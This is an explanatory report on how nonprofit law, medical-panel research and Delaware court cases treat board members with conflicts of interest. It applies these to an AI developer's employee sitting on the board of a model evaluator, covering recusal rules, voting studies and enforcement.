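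## What do nonprofit law and practice require of a conflicted board member?

Rules for nonprofit boards generally require a member with a conflict of interest to disclose it and stay out of the vote. Most also require her to leave the room, though she can often speak first. None of the main American and English rules expressly stops her from reading the papers or helping to set the agenda, and only New York's expressly restricts pressure on colleagues. Many of the rules were designed for business deals between a nonprofit and its directors, so they may not cover a decision about her employer's model.

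### The IRS procedure, step by step

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, publishes a sample conflict policy in its instructions for Form 1023, which charities use to apply for tax exemption. Nonprofits don't have to adopt the sample, which the IRS says "does not prescribe any specific requirements". A separate IRS page, *Form 1023*, describes it as a strategy that the agency encourages.

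The sample deals with transactions and similar arrangements, so a contract is the easiest example. Suppose developer A offers the evaluator early access to its next model and free computing time. In return, A wants thirty days to comment on any finding before the evaluator publishes it. The nine-member board must decide whether to accept.

A's employee must first disclose her financial interest, and the board must give her a chance to disclose all the material facts. Her salary counts as an interest because the policy covers pay from any organisation with which the evaluator is negotiating. She can choose which facts to emphasise, and her colleagues' questions will give her some idea of who has doubts about the offer.

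She then leaves while the other eight discuss and vote on whether she has a conflict. Under the policy, a financial interest is a conflict only if the board decides it is. The eight may be reluctant to rule against a colleague they like. If they decide she has no conflict, she can return and vote on the offer.

If they do find a conflict, she may still give a presentation about the offer, and the policy doesn't limit what she says or how long she speaks. She could explain how the early access would work, which the board may need to know, or she could argue for accepting. She leaves again before the discussion and the vote. The board has then heard A's case from someone who knows it well, but may not have heard the case against it from anyone equally well prepared.

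The chair may next appoint a disinterested person or committee to look into alternatives, and the board has to consider whether it could get a better deal from someone else with reasonable effort. This safeguard is useful when a charity rents an office from one of its directors, because there are other landlords, but only A can provide early access to A's model. The board could still compare the offer with the terms that other developers accept, or ask A for seven days instead of thirty. Whoever looks into this will probably need information from A, and A's employee is the obvious person to ask.

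If the board can't get a better deal, a majority of the disinterested directors must decide whether the agreement is fair, reasonable and in the evaluator's interest. A majority is five votes if all eight take part. The minutes must name everyone who disclosed an interest and everyone present for the discussion and vote. They must also record the alternatives the board considered and any votes.

A reader of these minutes could check whether she was in the room, but she may still have read the board's papers, spoken to colleagues beforehand or even helped A to write the offer. The sample policy takes away her vote (the first rung on the ladder of recusal) and her presence in the room (the third), but only part of her say in the discussion (the second), because she can make her case before it starts.

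### New York and California

Section 715-a of New York's Not-for-Profit Corporation Law (reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Conflict of interest policy*) requires nonprofits to have a conflict policy and lists what it must include. The policy must bar a person with a conflict from attending or taking part in the board's deliberation or vote. The board may ask her for background information or question her before the deliberation begins. Under the IRS sample policy, she may make a presentation without being asked. The difference could be small in practice if the board always invites her to speak.

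The policy must also prohibit the conflicted person from attempting to "influence improperly" the deliberation or vote. This ban covers informal contact, the sixth rung, because it is not limited to what she says at the meeting. If A's employee phoned two colleagues the night before and urged them to suppress a finding, she would probably break the rule. But section 715-a does not define "improperly", and she could say she had only explained how A's model works. The section does not mention the papers or the agenda.

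California's rule on self-dealing is less demanding. It covers a nonprofit's transactions in which a director has a material financial interest. Under section 5233 in NYU Law's *Corporations Code Section 5231-5239*, such a transaction is generally safe from challenge if it was fair, the nonprofit entered into it for its own benefit and could not reasonably have got a better deal, and the board approved it in good faith, knowing the facts. A majority of the directors in office must approve it, not counting the interested director's vote. The section does not require her to leave the room or stay silent, so it covers only the first rung.

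Five of the other eight members of the evaluator's board would have to approve A's offer, however many attended. The interested director may still count towards the quorum. If the quorum was six and three members were absent, A's employee could be the sixth member needed for a valid meeting, but all five of the others would have to vote for the motion for it to pass.

Abstaining does not always free a director from responsibility either. Under section 5237 of the same code, a director who abstains at a meeting where the board approves an improper loan or distribution of assets counts as having approved it, and could be personally liable along with those who voted yes.

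California also limits "interested persons" to 49% of a nonprofit's board, or at most four people out of nine, according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5227*. The term covers only people whom the nonprofit itself has paid for services in the past twelve months, apart from reasonable pay for serving as a director, and those people's close relatives. A's employee is not an interested person if the evaluator doesn't pay her, so all nine members could work for A without breaking this rule.

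### England and Wales

The Charity Commission regulates charities in England and Wales, where board members are usually called trustees. Its guide *Managing conflicts of interest in a charity* says that a charity's rules should at least require a trustee with a conflict to leave the relevant discussions, take no part in the decision or vote, and not count towards the quorum. All the trustees share responsibility for managing the conflict, so the other eight could not let A's employee alone decide when to leave.

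The Commission also wants trustees to consider removing a conflict before trying to manage it. For a serious conflict, the guide suggests changing the plan, asking the trustee to resign or not appointing her. Its examples of serious conflicts include those affecting decisions that involve significant money or risk, which might well cover a finding that could delay the release of A's model. The Scottish charity regulator, OSCR, similarly advises charities to review the make-up of the board if conflicts are frequent and several trustees have to withdraw.

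The Commission updated its full guidance in April 2026 (Pritchard and Sinclair, *Managing conflicts of interest*, 2026). Some lawyers think it leaves too little room for judgement. Mills & Reeve's *Conflict, loyalty and proportionality* (2026) points out that charities' own rules commonly let a conflicted trustee stay to inform the discussion if the others invite her, whereas the Commission's default steps require a trustee with a financial conflict to leave the meeting. The firm gives the example of a membership charity whose trustees are all members, where excluding everyone with an interest would leave nobody to set the subscription. Withers' *Charity Commission issues updated guidance on conflicts of interest* objects on similar grounds to an absolute ban on taking part in the decision.

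A rule for all developers would create the same difficulty for an oversight body made up entirely of developers' employees, but not for the evaluator's board, because eight of its members have no conflict.

The table places the four sets of rules on the ladder, from least to most demanding, assuming that each rule applies to the decision.

| Rule | What it takes away | What A's employee may keep |
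|---|---|---|
| California, section 5233 | The effect of her vote | Everything else, including her part in the discussion |
| IRS sample policy | Her vote, her place in the room and her part in the discussion after her presentation | A presentation, the papers, the agenda and informal contact |
| New York, section 715-a | Her vote, her place in the room, her part in the deliberation and "improper" influence | Background information and answers if the board asks, the papers and the agenda |
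| Charity Commission minimum | Her vote, her part in the discussion and her place in the quorum; for a financial conflict, also her place in the room | The papers, the agenda and informal contact |

### Does a verdict on a model count?

Under the IRS sample policy, A's employee has a financial interest only if the evaluator has, or is negotiating, a transaction or arrangement with A. An agreement to test an unreleased model would probably qualify, but the steps that follow concern whether to enter into the agreement, not whether to publish the finding that A's model failed. If A lets anyone download the model and the evaluator tests it without contacting the company, the policy seems not to apply.

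The sample policy would also do little to keep developer A's employee from judging developer B's model. The employee receives no pay from B, and the policy doesn't cover what A might gain if its competitor fails.

Some of the steps make little sense for a verdict. The board cannot ask another supplier for a more advantageous finding, and it is not enough to consider whether the decision is in the evaluator's own interest. If a harsh report this year might lead A to refuse access next year, the board could sincerely conclude that softer wording would be best for the evaluator, even though readers would learn less about the danger. The sample is meant to protect the nonprofit when a deal might benefit one of its directors, but the people who rely on an evaluator's findings are mostly outside the organisation.

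The IRS gives a wider definition in its instructions for Form 990, an annual return that many tax-exempt organisations file and that includes questions about their governance. The instructions describe a conflict as arising when someone in authority could benefit financially from a decision, including through a benefit to a business with which they are closely associated. This definition does not require a transaction, so an employee whose shares in A would lose value if the evaluator published the finding would plainly have a conflict.

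But the definition leaves out competing duties to two organisations when the person has no material financial interest at stake and receives no benefit. The IRS gives the example of someone who sits on the boards of two charities, one of which opposes a bill that the other is about to consider endorsing. The director may feel torn, but has nothing to gain financially from either decision.

A board member has a conflict of loyalty when a duty or attachment to another person or organisation competes with her duty to the nonprofit. The Council on Foundations' *Conflicts of Interest and Form 1023* warns grant-making foundations that personal and political involvements can create such conflicts too. An AI developer's employee may have both a financial conflict and a conflict of loyalty, because she earns her living from the developer and also owes it loyalty. If she has sold her shares and her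 salary doesn't depend on the finding, she could argue that only the conflict of loyalty remains. It is unclear whether Form 990's definition of a conflict of interest would still cover her, since it includes benefits to a closely associated business but excludes competing duties that bring the person no benefit.

The English guidance deals with her case much more directly. The Charity Commission's list of people and organisations that can give rise to a conflict of loyalty starts with the trustee's employer. The Commission also defines financial conflicts broadly, to cover any decision from which a trustee, or an organisation connected to her, could get money or "something else of value". Clearing A's model could create both kinds of conflict, and so could failing B's if A was likely to win customers as a result.

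New York's section 715-a requires a nonprofit's conflict-of-interest policy to define the circumstances that constitute a conflict, but leaves the definition to the nonprofit. Directors must also submit a statement each year listing any organisation that employs them and has "a relationship" with the nonprofit. A's employee would have to list A if the evaluator had an agreement with it. But if the board had borrowed its definition from the IRS sample, it might have a record of her job and no rule excluding her from the verdict.

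California's self-dealing rule applies only to transactions, so it would not normally cover the board's verdict. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5234* concerns contracts with another organisation that shares a director with the nonprofit, and A's employee is not one of A's directors. Section 5231 requires every director to act in good faith and in a way she believes to be in the nonprofit's best interests. This duty applies when the board votes on a finding, but it does not specify whether a conflicted director should leave the room.

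A board can adopt a better rule despite these gaps. New York's requirements are a minimum, and the IRS advises organisations to use whatever policy suits them best. The evaluator could define a conflict as any decision that might noticeably affect a member's employer or the employer's competitors. It could then follow the IRS procedure, but skip the search for a better deal and replace the presentation with written answers to the board's questions. The American and English rules do not bind bodies that are not nonprofits, such as the UN's scientific panel or a commercial assessor like Goodfire, so these bodies would have to write such a rule themselves.

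### Having a policy and following it

Ostrower's *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (2007), an Urban Institute survey of more than 5,100 nonprofits, found that only about half had a written conflict-of-interest policy. In the previous two years, 21% of the nonprofits had bought or rented goods, services or property from a board member or a connected company, as had over 41% of those that spent more than $10 million a year.

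The nonprofits reported their own conduct, so the true figures may be higher. Purchases from directors are also a poor guide to how boards act when they must judge a director's employer, which few nonprofits ever have to do. The figure for written policies is probably out of date, because the IRS added its governance questions to Form 990 soon afterwards and an organisation that answers "No" may look careless.

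Answering "Yes" doesn't prove much, though, because an organisation may do so if it had a written policy by the end of its tax year, even if the board adopted it in the final week. Organisations that say they monitor and enforce their policy must describe how, including any restrictions they place on people with conflicts. In one return reproduced by ProPublica, this description repeats part of the IRS sample almost word for word, so it explains the procedure but doesn't show whether a director ever left the room because of a conflict.

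A truthful answer to another question on the form can suggest a practice that the organisation does not follow. The organisation must state whether it gave every voting board member a complete copy of the return before filing it. According to the instructions, it may answer "Yes" if it emailed the copy to all of them, even if nobody read it, though it must describe its review process, or lack of one, elsewhere on the return.

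Boards often fail to follow the rules because trustees, most of them volunteers, don't recognise a conflict when it arises, rather than because they are dishonest. In a press release, the Charity Commission attributes most unmanaged conflicts in its casework to this lack of awareness. A's employee and her colleagues would probably notice a conflict if the evaluator were about to sign a contract with A, but they could easily miss one when the board votes on a pass mark that happens to suit A's model, because the vote involves no payment and the motion doesn't mention the company.

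A board can also follow its policy perfectly and still make a bad decision. Suppose A's employee gives a misleading presentation and leaves when the policy requires, and the other eight members vote to withhold a sound finding because they believed her. Her absence could also lead to a bad decision if she was the only member who could have spotted a mistake in the test. To learn how often either happens, researchers would have to compare boards' decisions rather than count written policies.

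### Who can challenge a breach?

The IRS sample policy leaves enforcement to the board. If the board has reasonable cause to believe that a member has failed to disclose a conflict, it tells her why and gives her a chance to explain. If her explanation doesn't satisfy the board, it takes "appropriate disciplinary and corrective action". The policy doesn't specify that action, so her eight colleagues would have to decide both whether she broke the rules and what to do about it.

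The IRS says in its answers to common questions that it uses the governance answers on Form 990 to assess whether organisations are complying with tax law. A charity that overpaid a director's company could have broken that law, but an evaluator that softened a finding after its board heard from a developer's employee might not have.

In California, the attorney general can sue over self-dealing. So can the nonprofit itself, a director, an officer or someone with the attorney general's permission, but only if the attorney general is also a party to the case. Most of them have between two and three years to sue, depending on whether anyone sent the attorney general written notice of the transaction, while the attorney general has ten. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law*, the attorney general holds that the rules also apply to nonprofits from elsewhere that operate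 in California.

Neither Developer B nor a customer who had relied on a lenient verdict could bring such a case on its own. The remedies would not help them much either. A court can order the director to hand over her profits, return property or pay damages to the nonprofit. If A's employee had persuaded the board to delay a finding, she would have taken nothing from the evaluator that a court could make her give back.

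New York's remedies for deals with directors and other insiders also focus on money. Under the version of section 715 in Justia's *2015 New York Laws* (2015), the attorney general could seek up to double the benefit improperly obtained. A board that has broken the approval rules for such a deal may be able to ratify it afterwards. The conditions listed in FindLaw's *NPC § 715* include a written account of the violation and new procedures to prevent another.

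In *Let's talk about conflicts of interest in charities* (2026), published by the English regulator, the Charity Commission, a case manager says that the subject comes up in cases "more than almost anything else". The law firm rradar quotes the Commission's finding that compliance cases about alleged private benefit rose by 23% in a year, although they involved only a very small percentage of charities. That figure covers many kinds of private benefit, so it does not show how often a conflicted trustee stayed for a vote. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, notes that the Commission treats serious failures to manage conflicts as evidence of misconduct or mismanagement, which can lead to formal action.

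The best-known recent case involved the Captain Tom Foundation, a charity named after an army veteran who had raised millions for the health service. The Commission disqualified two of the charity's trustees, members of his family, after finding that they had benefited privately. Payments and contracts leave records that an investigator can follow, but if A's employee had telephoned two colleagues before a vote, the Commission would probably hear about it only if one of them complained.

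## What do studies of medical panels show about members with conflicts?

Studies of medical panels show that experts with ties to a company are somewhat more likely to vote for its products. There is less evidence that their votes change the outcome, and very little on whether they sway their colleagues. Most studies cover members who voted despite a conflict, so they can't directly show how much influence a recused member keeps.

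### Why look at medicine?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and it asks committees of outside experts for advice on some of these medicines. Like the evaluator's board, these committees consider a specific company's product, and the company may gain or lose a great deal from the verdict. Members must disclose their financial interests to the FDA, and researchers can use the published transcripts to compare those interests with votes.

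The FDA isn't bound by its advisory committees' votes, but it usually acts in line with them. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), Daval, Teng and colleagues examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that 88% of the FDA's actions matched the committee's vote. Panels that write treatment guidelines for doctors offer a second comparison.

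The biggest difference between medical panels and AI oversight bodies is that most conflicts on medical panels come from consulting, research money or shares, while an AI developer's employee depends on the developer for her living. Some medical guideline panels, including those that follow the American Heart Association's *Disclosure Policy* (2019), would not accept her as a member.

An FDA committee may include one non-voting member who represents the drug industry and is exempt from the conflict rules. These representatives are probably the closest match to an AI developer's employee on an oversight body, but the best-known study of FDA votes left them out. In April 2025, the FDA announced that it would remove these representatives from its committees where the law allowed.

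FDA committees also meet in public, unlike a private board, so a member who argues for a company's drug does so in front of reporters and the company's competitors.

### Do members with ties vote differently?

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covered all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings. The most common conflicts were consulting and investments, and only 19% of the consulting ties were worth more than $10,000.

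For the voting analysis, Lurie and colleagues picked one yes-or-no question about a specific drug from each of 76 meetings. They compared members with and without conflicts at the same meeting, since a good drug gets more votes from everybody. They had to leave out unanimous votes and meetings without conflicts, which left only 23 meetings.

Members with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.03 to 1.17. If 60 of 100 members without conflicts voted yes, about 66 of 100 members with conflicts would too.

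Oddly, the effect came from members with ties to a competitor, who were 1.20 times as likely to support the drug (interval 1.12 to 1.28). For members with ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, the figure was 0.74 (interval 0.39 to 1.39). That result comes from only 11 meetings and is compatible with a substantial bias in either direction.

Lurie and colleagues found a similar result when they simulated the votes of members tied to a competitor. They drew each member's vote at random, setting the probability of a yes to the share of yes votes among members without conflicts at that meeting. The simulations averaged 29.5 yes votes, but the members actually cast 36.

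Lurie and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. A member who consults for one drug company may be friendlier to the whole industry, and so support a rival's drug. The FDA may also have screened out people with large ties to the sponsor more strictly than people with ties to its competitors. The first explanation is another reason not to assume that developer A's employee will be harsh on developer B's model.

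Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) had far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It also separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. An odds ratio of 1 means the tie made no difference. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming 60% of members without ties would support the sponsor.

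| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Would support the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| The sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 64% |
| The sponsor only | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 69% |
| A seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 88% |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if ties had no effect. The result for members with ties to several companies could easily be due to chance, while the other two are harder to explain that way.

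Someone who works for several companies may depend less on any one of them, and may not want to upset the others by favouring one. They may also be a leading expert in high demand. A's employee has an exclusive tie, since developers rarely let their staff work for competitors. The advisory-board figure of 4.97 is probably the closest to her situation, but it would be rash to assume that it applies to employees of AI companies too.

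### Do their votes change the result?

A biased vote changes the result only if the other votes are closely divided. Lurie and colleagues tested this by removing the votes of everyone with a conflict and recounting. Among the 43 meetings in the voting analysis where members with conflicts had voted, the recount was less favourable to the drug at 31, more favourable at eight and unchanged at four. At the 31 meetings, the margin typically moved by three votes, and by as many as eight, but the recount did not reverse the majority at any of the 43.

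The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that the FDA's supporters took this as proof that its conflict policies worked. It also reported that no result would have changed at any of the 221 meetings. This overstates the finding, because most of those meetings were not part of the recount. The result is still fairly credible, partly because Lurie and his colleagues had no obvious reason to play down the effect of conflicts. They worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about members' interests.

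The committee was unanimous at 34 of the 76 meetings, so removing votes could not have reversed the result at those meetings. An evaluator's board may have more close votes if its staff settle the easy cases and send it only the hard ones.

In 2005, just after the study period, the committee considered a closer case, the safety of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the votes of members with conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The study would have excluded this meeting even if it had fallen within the study period, because the FDA classed it as a general meeting.

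Lurie and colleagues overstate one of their own results. They write that each person with a conflict made it 10% more likely that "the meeting would favor the index drug" (the drug under review). The figure behind this claim, 1.10, compares individual members' votes, and a 10% rise in one member's chance of voting yes may not change the committee's decision. RAPS's *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, repeats the claim.

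### How often does the FDA recuse members?

During the period Lurie and colleagues studied, the FDA recused committee members only 22 times, or in about 1% of their appearances. The transcripts include a reason for only four of these recusals. In one, a member withdrew because he had invented a competing product. He lost his vote, but he still gave the committee his views in a presentation during the public part of the same meeting, where he disclosed his conflict.

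The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a more recent count in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). The report covers 17 meetings of the committees that consider opioid painkillers, from June 2018 to May 2025. The FDA sent members 496 invitations to these meetings, and 15 led to a recusal, or about 3%. Its 17 other drug committees sent 2,566 invitations over a similar period, and 123 led to a recusal, or about 5%. These rates are higher than 1%, but GAO counted people who were invited and stayed away because of a potential conflict, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

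A member who is recused in GAO's sense takes no part in the meeting, including the vote. Neither count covers what she might have told colleagues beforehand.

The FDA can also grant a waiver to let a member take part despite a financial conflict. In January 2025 it granted one to someone who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing firms, because it needed the person's expertise and considered the shares too small a part of their investments to matter. The 17 other committees received 51 waivers, 24 of them for the cancer drugs committee. The FDA relies on members to report their own interests and does not check other sources, so it could miss conflicts that members forget or hide.

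Recusal can also leave a gap in a committee's knowledge. Lurie and colleagues mention that no cardiologist attended a meeting about a diabetes drug's effects on the heart and blood vessels, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

### A guideline that barred conflicted experts from voting

The American College of Chest Physicians tried a stricter approach in the ninth edition of its guidelines on antithrombotic drugs, which prevent or treat blood clots. As Guyatt, Norris and colleagues explain, a methodologist (a specialist in judging evidence) with no important conflict led each chapter's panel. The college counted intellectual conflicts as well as financial ones.

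According to *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, the policy divided conflicts into primary and secondary ones, and only primary conflicts barred a panellist from voting on the recommendation concerned. An abstract with the same title by Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues describes the restriction as a ban on discussing the recommendation. These are different degrees of recusal, and a panellist who had read only one description might reasonably have misunderstood the rule.

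The guideline had 628 recommendations, and the panellists voted anonymously on nine controversial ones at a final conference. Neumann, Akl and colleagues (*Low anonymous voting compliance with the novel policy for managing conflicts*, 2013) later surveyed the attendees and compared their answers with their public declarations of conflicts.

On eight of the nine controversies, between 6% and 39% of the panellists had a conflict. Most of the experts whom the policy barred from voting apparently voted anyway. All 14 people who should have abstained on one of the eight controversies did so, but on the other seven, the proportion who abstained ranged from one person out of 19 to one out of three.

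To test whether ineligible votes could have changed the results, Neumann and colleagues assumed that all of them had gone to the winning side. Suppose a recommendation won by 18 votes to 12, and eight of the voters were ineligible. Removing all eight from the winning side leaves it with 10 votes against 12, so the result could have been different. On this assumption, the ineligible votes may have affected two of the eight recommendations. Both concerned heparin, an anti-clotting drug. One compared it with a compression device plus aspirin after orthopaedic surgery, and the other compared it with a different class of anti-clotting drugs.

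The assumption is deliberately pessimistic. If the ineligible votes had split evenly, removing them would have left the margin unchanged. The study therefore identifies results that breaches of the policy might have changed, but does not show that the breaches changed them.

The case complicates recommendations for a secret ballot, which protects members from pressure by a conflicted colleague but makes it easier for that colleague to vote when she shouldn't. A board can keep its ballot secret and still guard against improper votes if someone gives ballots only to eligible members, or checks that the others abstain, as the heart associations do. *Guideline Executive Committee Policy for Managing Potential Conflicts of Interest*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), puts a co-chair without a relevant conflict in charge of the voting and requires a record of recusals.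 It lets conflicted members join the discussion once they have declared their interests.

Other guideline producers have also broken their own rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 41 organisations that required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts. Twenty-five of them had produced a guideline for which most committee members disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies.

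The college has since moved towards choosing members who don't need to be recused. Its April 2023 conflict policy describes an effort to form panels without financial or intellectual conflicts.

### What does the systematic review add?

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of earlier studies to compare how often documents favoured a drug or device when the people responsible for them did or did not have financial conflicts. A relative risk above 1 means that favourable recommendations were more common where there were conflicts.

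| Type of document | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | 86 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | 629 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | 284 |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | 457 |
| All four types | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | 1,456 |

The first four intervals all include 1, so none of those results rules out that conflicts made no difference. The combined result does rule this out, but Nejstgaard and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance, and it mixes committee reports with opinion pieces, which may have a single author and no vote. Still, all four estimates point in the same direction, and a modest association seems more likely than none.

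A larger problem is that 15 of the 21 studies in the review had a risk of confounding, because the documents they compared might have differed in ways other than their authors' conflicts. If one group of guidelines covered a very effective drug and another a mediocre one, the first would be more favourable whoever wrote it. Only one study in the review looked at non-financial interests. It compared breast-screening guidelines with and without radiologists among their authors. Those with radiologists were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening, but the study covered only 12 guidelines and the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 4.77.

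In the most recent review of FDA committees, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand searched for studies up to November 2024 and found 18. The evidence linking members' conflicts to voting outcomes was mixed, and some studies found no significant association. The review covered voting members and public speakers, so it did not test whether committees decide differently when they recuse a member.

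### Who has ties, and who gets to vote?

Companies may hire an expert as a consultant because she already thinks well of their drug. She would then have voted for it without the money, and comparing her with her colleagues would overstate the payment's effect. The same problem would arise with A's employee if she joined A because she already agreed with its approach to safety.

*Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) notes that experts with links to industry may also be better informed, and uses a statistical model to separate FDA committee members' skill from their bias. If members with ties recognise good drugs sooner than their colleagues do, some of their extra yes votes are correct, but simple vote comparisons count those votes as signs of bias.

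Screening by the FDA probably works in the opposite direction. If the FDA recuses the people with the strongest ties, researchers see votes only from those with weaker ones. A study could then find little bias because the rules had already removed the most biased members. Its results would tell us little about how people would vote if the FDA recused no one, especially employees of the sponsor, whom the study would not have observed.

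### Why can't a vote count show persuasion?

Suppose three of the evaluator's eight disinterested board members want to clear A's model and five do not. A's employee argues for clearing it, persuades three of the five, and then votes to clear it too. A researcher who has only the record of the votes removes her vote and recounts.

| Situation | Votes to clear the model | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
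| The recorded vote | 7 | 2 |
| The researcher removes her vote | 6 | 2 |
| She had never joined the board | 3 | 5 |

The recounts by Lurie and colleagues remove conflicted members' votes but keep every other member's vote as it was. They therefore show what would happen if a conflicted member argued her case and then abstained, which is the weakest form of recusal. If an employee reversed a panel's decision by persuading other members, a researcher using this method could conclude that she had made no difference.

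Persuasion can make a biased member look less biased. In the example, 75% of the other members voted the way she did, but only 38% would have without her. If she had persuaded all of them, the vote would have been unanimous, and Lurie and colleagues would have left the meeting out of their comparison of individual votes.

Lurie and colleagues made one attempt to detect influence on other members, by checking whether committees with a higher share of conflicted members were more favourable to the drugs they considered. They found no such relationship across the 76 meetings. This is some evidence against a large effect, but the meetings concerned different drugs, and the test counted a silent member with a conflict the same as a persuasive one. It also left out recused members, whose influence matters most here.

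Companies seem to value having people speak at meetings even when those people cannot vote. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a public speaker to an FDA meeting. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, the odds of favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times higher for speakers with financial conflicts. A later study, summarised in HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval*, found a smaller difference, with speakers who disclosed a conflict 11% more likely to recommend approval. These figures do not show whether the testimony changed any committee member's mind.

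Laboratory experiments on advice can measure such changes because the experimenters decide who hears what. FDA records might allow a rougher test. From 2008 a law limited how many waivers the agency could grant, and the limit tightened each year until Congress removed it in 2012. Researchers could check whether members without conflicts voted differently as colleagues with conflicts became rarer. They would have to account for changes in the drugs and in the membership over the same years, which could easily have affected votes more than the colleagues' conflicts did.

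An evaluator could collect more direct evidence by asking its members to record a provisional vote before each discussion. Any change between the provisional and final votes would reflect the influence of everyone in the room, so the evaluator would also have to randomise whether the employee attended. With only a few verdicts a year, it might need a decade to learn much.

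## How strict must a recusal be to work?

A recusal needs to begin before the matter reaches the board, and to cover private contact with staff and advisers as well as the vote. Two lawsuits from Delaware, whose company law governs many large American firms, show why. In each case, a technology founder wanted his company to buy another company in which he owned a large stake, and he withdrew from at least part of the decision. The lawyers had emails and sworn testimony, which can show what a recused member told people in private, while studies of votes can't.

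### Elon Musk and SolarCity

In 2016, Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar panel installer. Elon Musk was the chairman and largest shareholder of both companies, and Tesla's chief executive. SolarCity, which his cousins had founded, was running short of cash, and some of Tesla's shareholders sued, claiming that Musk had used Tesla to rescue his own investment.

Tesla's board decided that Musk and Antonio Gracias, who both also sat on SolarCity's board, should not vote on buying SolarCity. But it let them join some discussions of strategy because they knew the solar industry. The board did not discuss whether to recuse Musk's brother Kimbal, who owned SolarCity shares, and he voted.

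The judge, Slights (2022), in *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, described what Musk did before and after the board recused him:

- In February 2016 he discussed the purchase with his cousin Lyndon Rive of SolarCity. He also asked Tesla's finance chief for an analysis of it, two days before raising the idea with Tesla's board.
- He later told Rive that Tesla would lend SolarCity money to keep it going until the sale, which the board had not approved.
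- In June he called the board meeting that settled the first offer, and reviewed a draft of the offer letter beforehand.
- In July he had frequent calls with Evercore, the bank advising Tesla, and pressed it to work faster. Evercore told him that Tesla should lower its offer a day before it told the board.
- That same month, while the two companies were still negotiating, he published a plan telling the public that the time had come for Tesla to buy SolarCity.

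At the June meeting, Evercore suggested offering $25 to $27 for each SolarCity share. Musk seems to have proposed $28.50. He then left, and the remaining directors approved an opening range of about $26.50 to $28.50. The minutes could truthfully record that he did not vote, even though the top of the range matched his figure.

The board did not do everything he wanted, though. It turned down the purchase in February and March, and it refused to make the loan. Robyn Denholm, a director with no financial interest in SolarCity, led the negotiations and the checks on SolarCity's finances for nearly six weeks. When Evercore discovered how little cash SolarCity had, the board cut its offer. The final deal was worth about $25.37 a share when the companies announced it, below the opening range.

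Slights ruled for Musk after an eleven-day trial, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2023. Slights applied the strictest test in Delaware company law, "entire fairness", which covers both the price and how the parties arrived at it. He found that the price was fair and that Musk had not dominated the board. But he thought Musk had been far too involved, and that the board's rules about when Musk should stay out were imprecise and loosely enforced. Goodwin's *Delaware Chancery Court Reemphasizes Importance of Properly Handling Board Conflicts* (2022), a law firm's summary, notes how often the judge criticised the board even though he ruled for Musk, its chairman.

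Slights wrote in a footnote that Musk should have stepped away from the whole matter and given specific input only when asked, under clearly recorded rules. He also wrote that Tesla's board should have handed the decision to a special committee of plainly independent directors, even if only one director qualified.

### Larry Ellison and NetSuite

Oracle bought NetSuite, a business software company, in the same year. Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder and executive chairman, owned a large stake in both companies. Oracle's shareholders alleged that he had forced Oracle to overpay, and that he and his family had received nearly $4 billion from the sale.

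Ellison withdrew much more fully than Musk. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation* (2025) describes how he left a board meeting in January 2016 before managers presented NetSuite as a possible purchase. In March the board gave a special committee of three directors full power over the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and its own bank, Moelis. It chose Moelis largely because the bank had suggested alternatives to NetSuite and seemed able to challenge Oracle's managers. The managers presented their valuations to the committee but left before it made decisions.

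The committee met 15 times over seven months. It first offered $100 a share, and was prepared to abandon the deal when NetSuite held out for $120. The two sides agreed on $109. NetSuite's largest independent shareholder then pressed for $133, and the committee refused to raise its offer.

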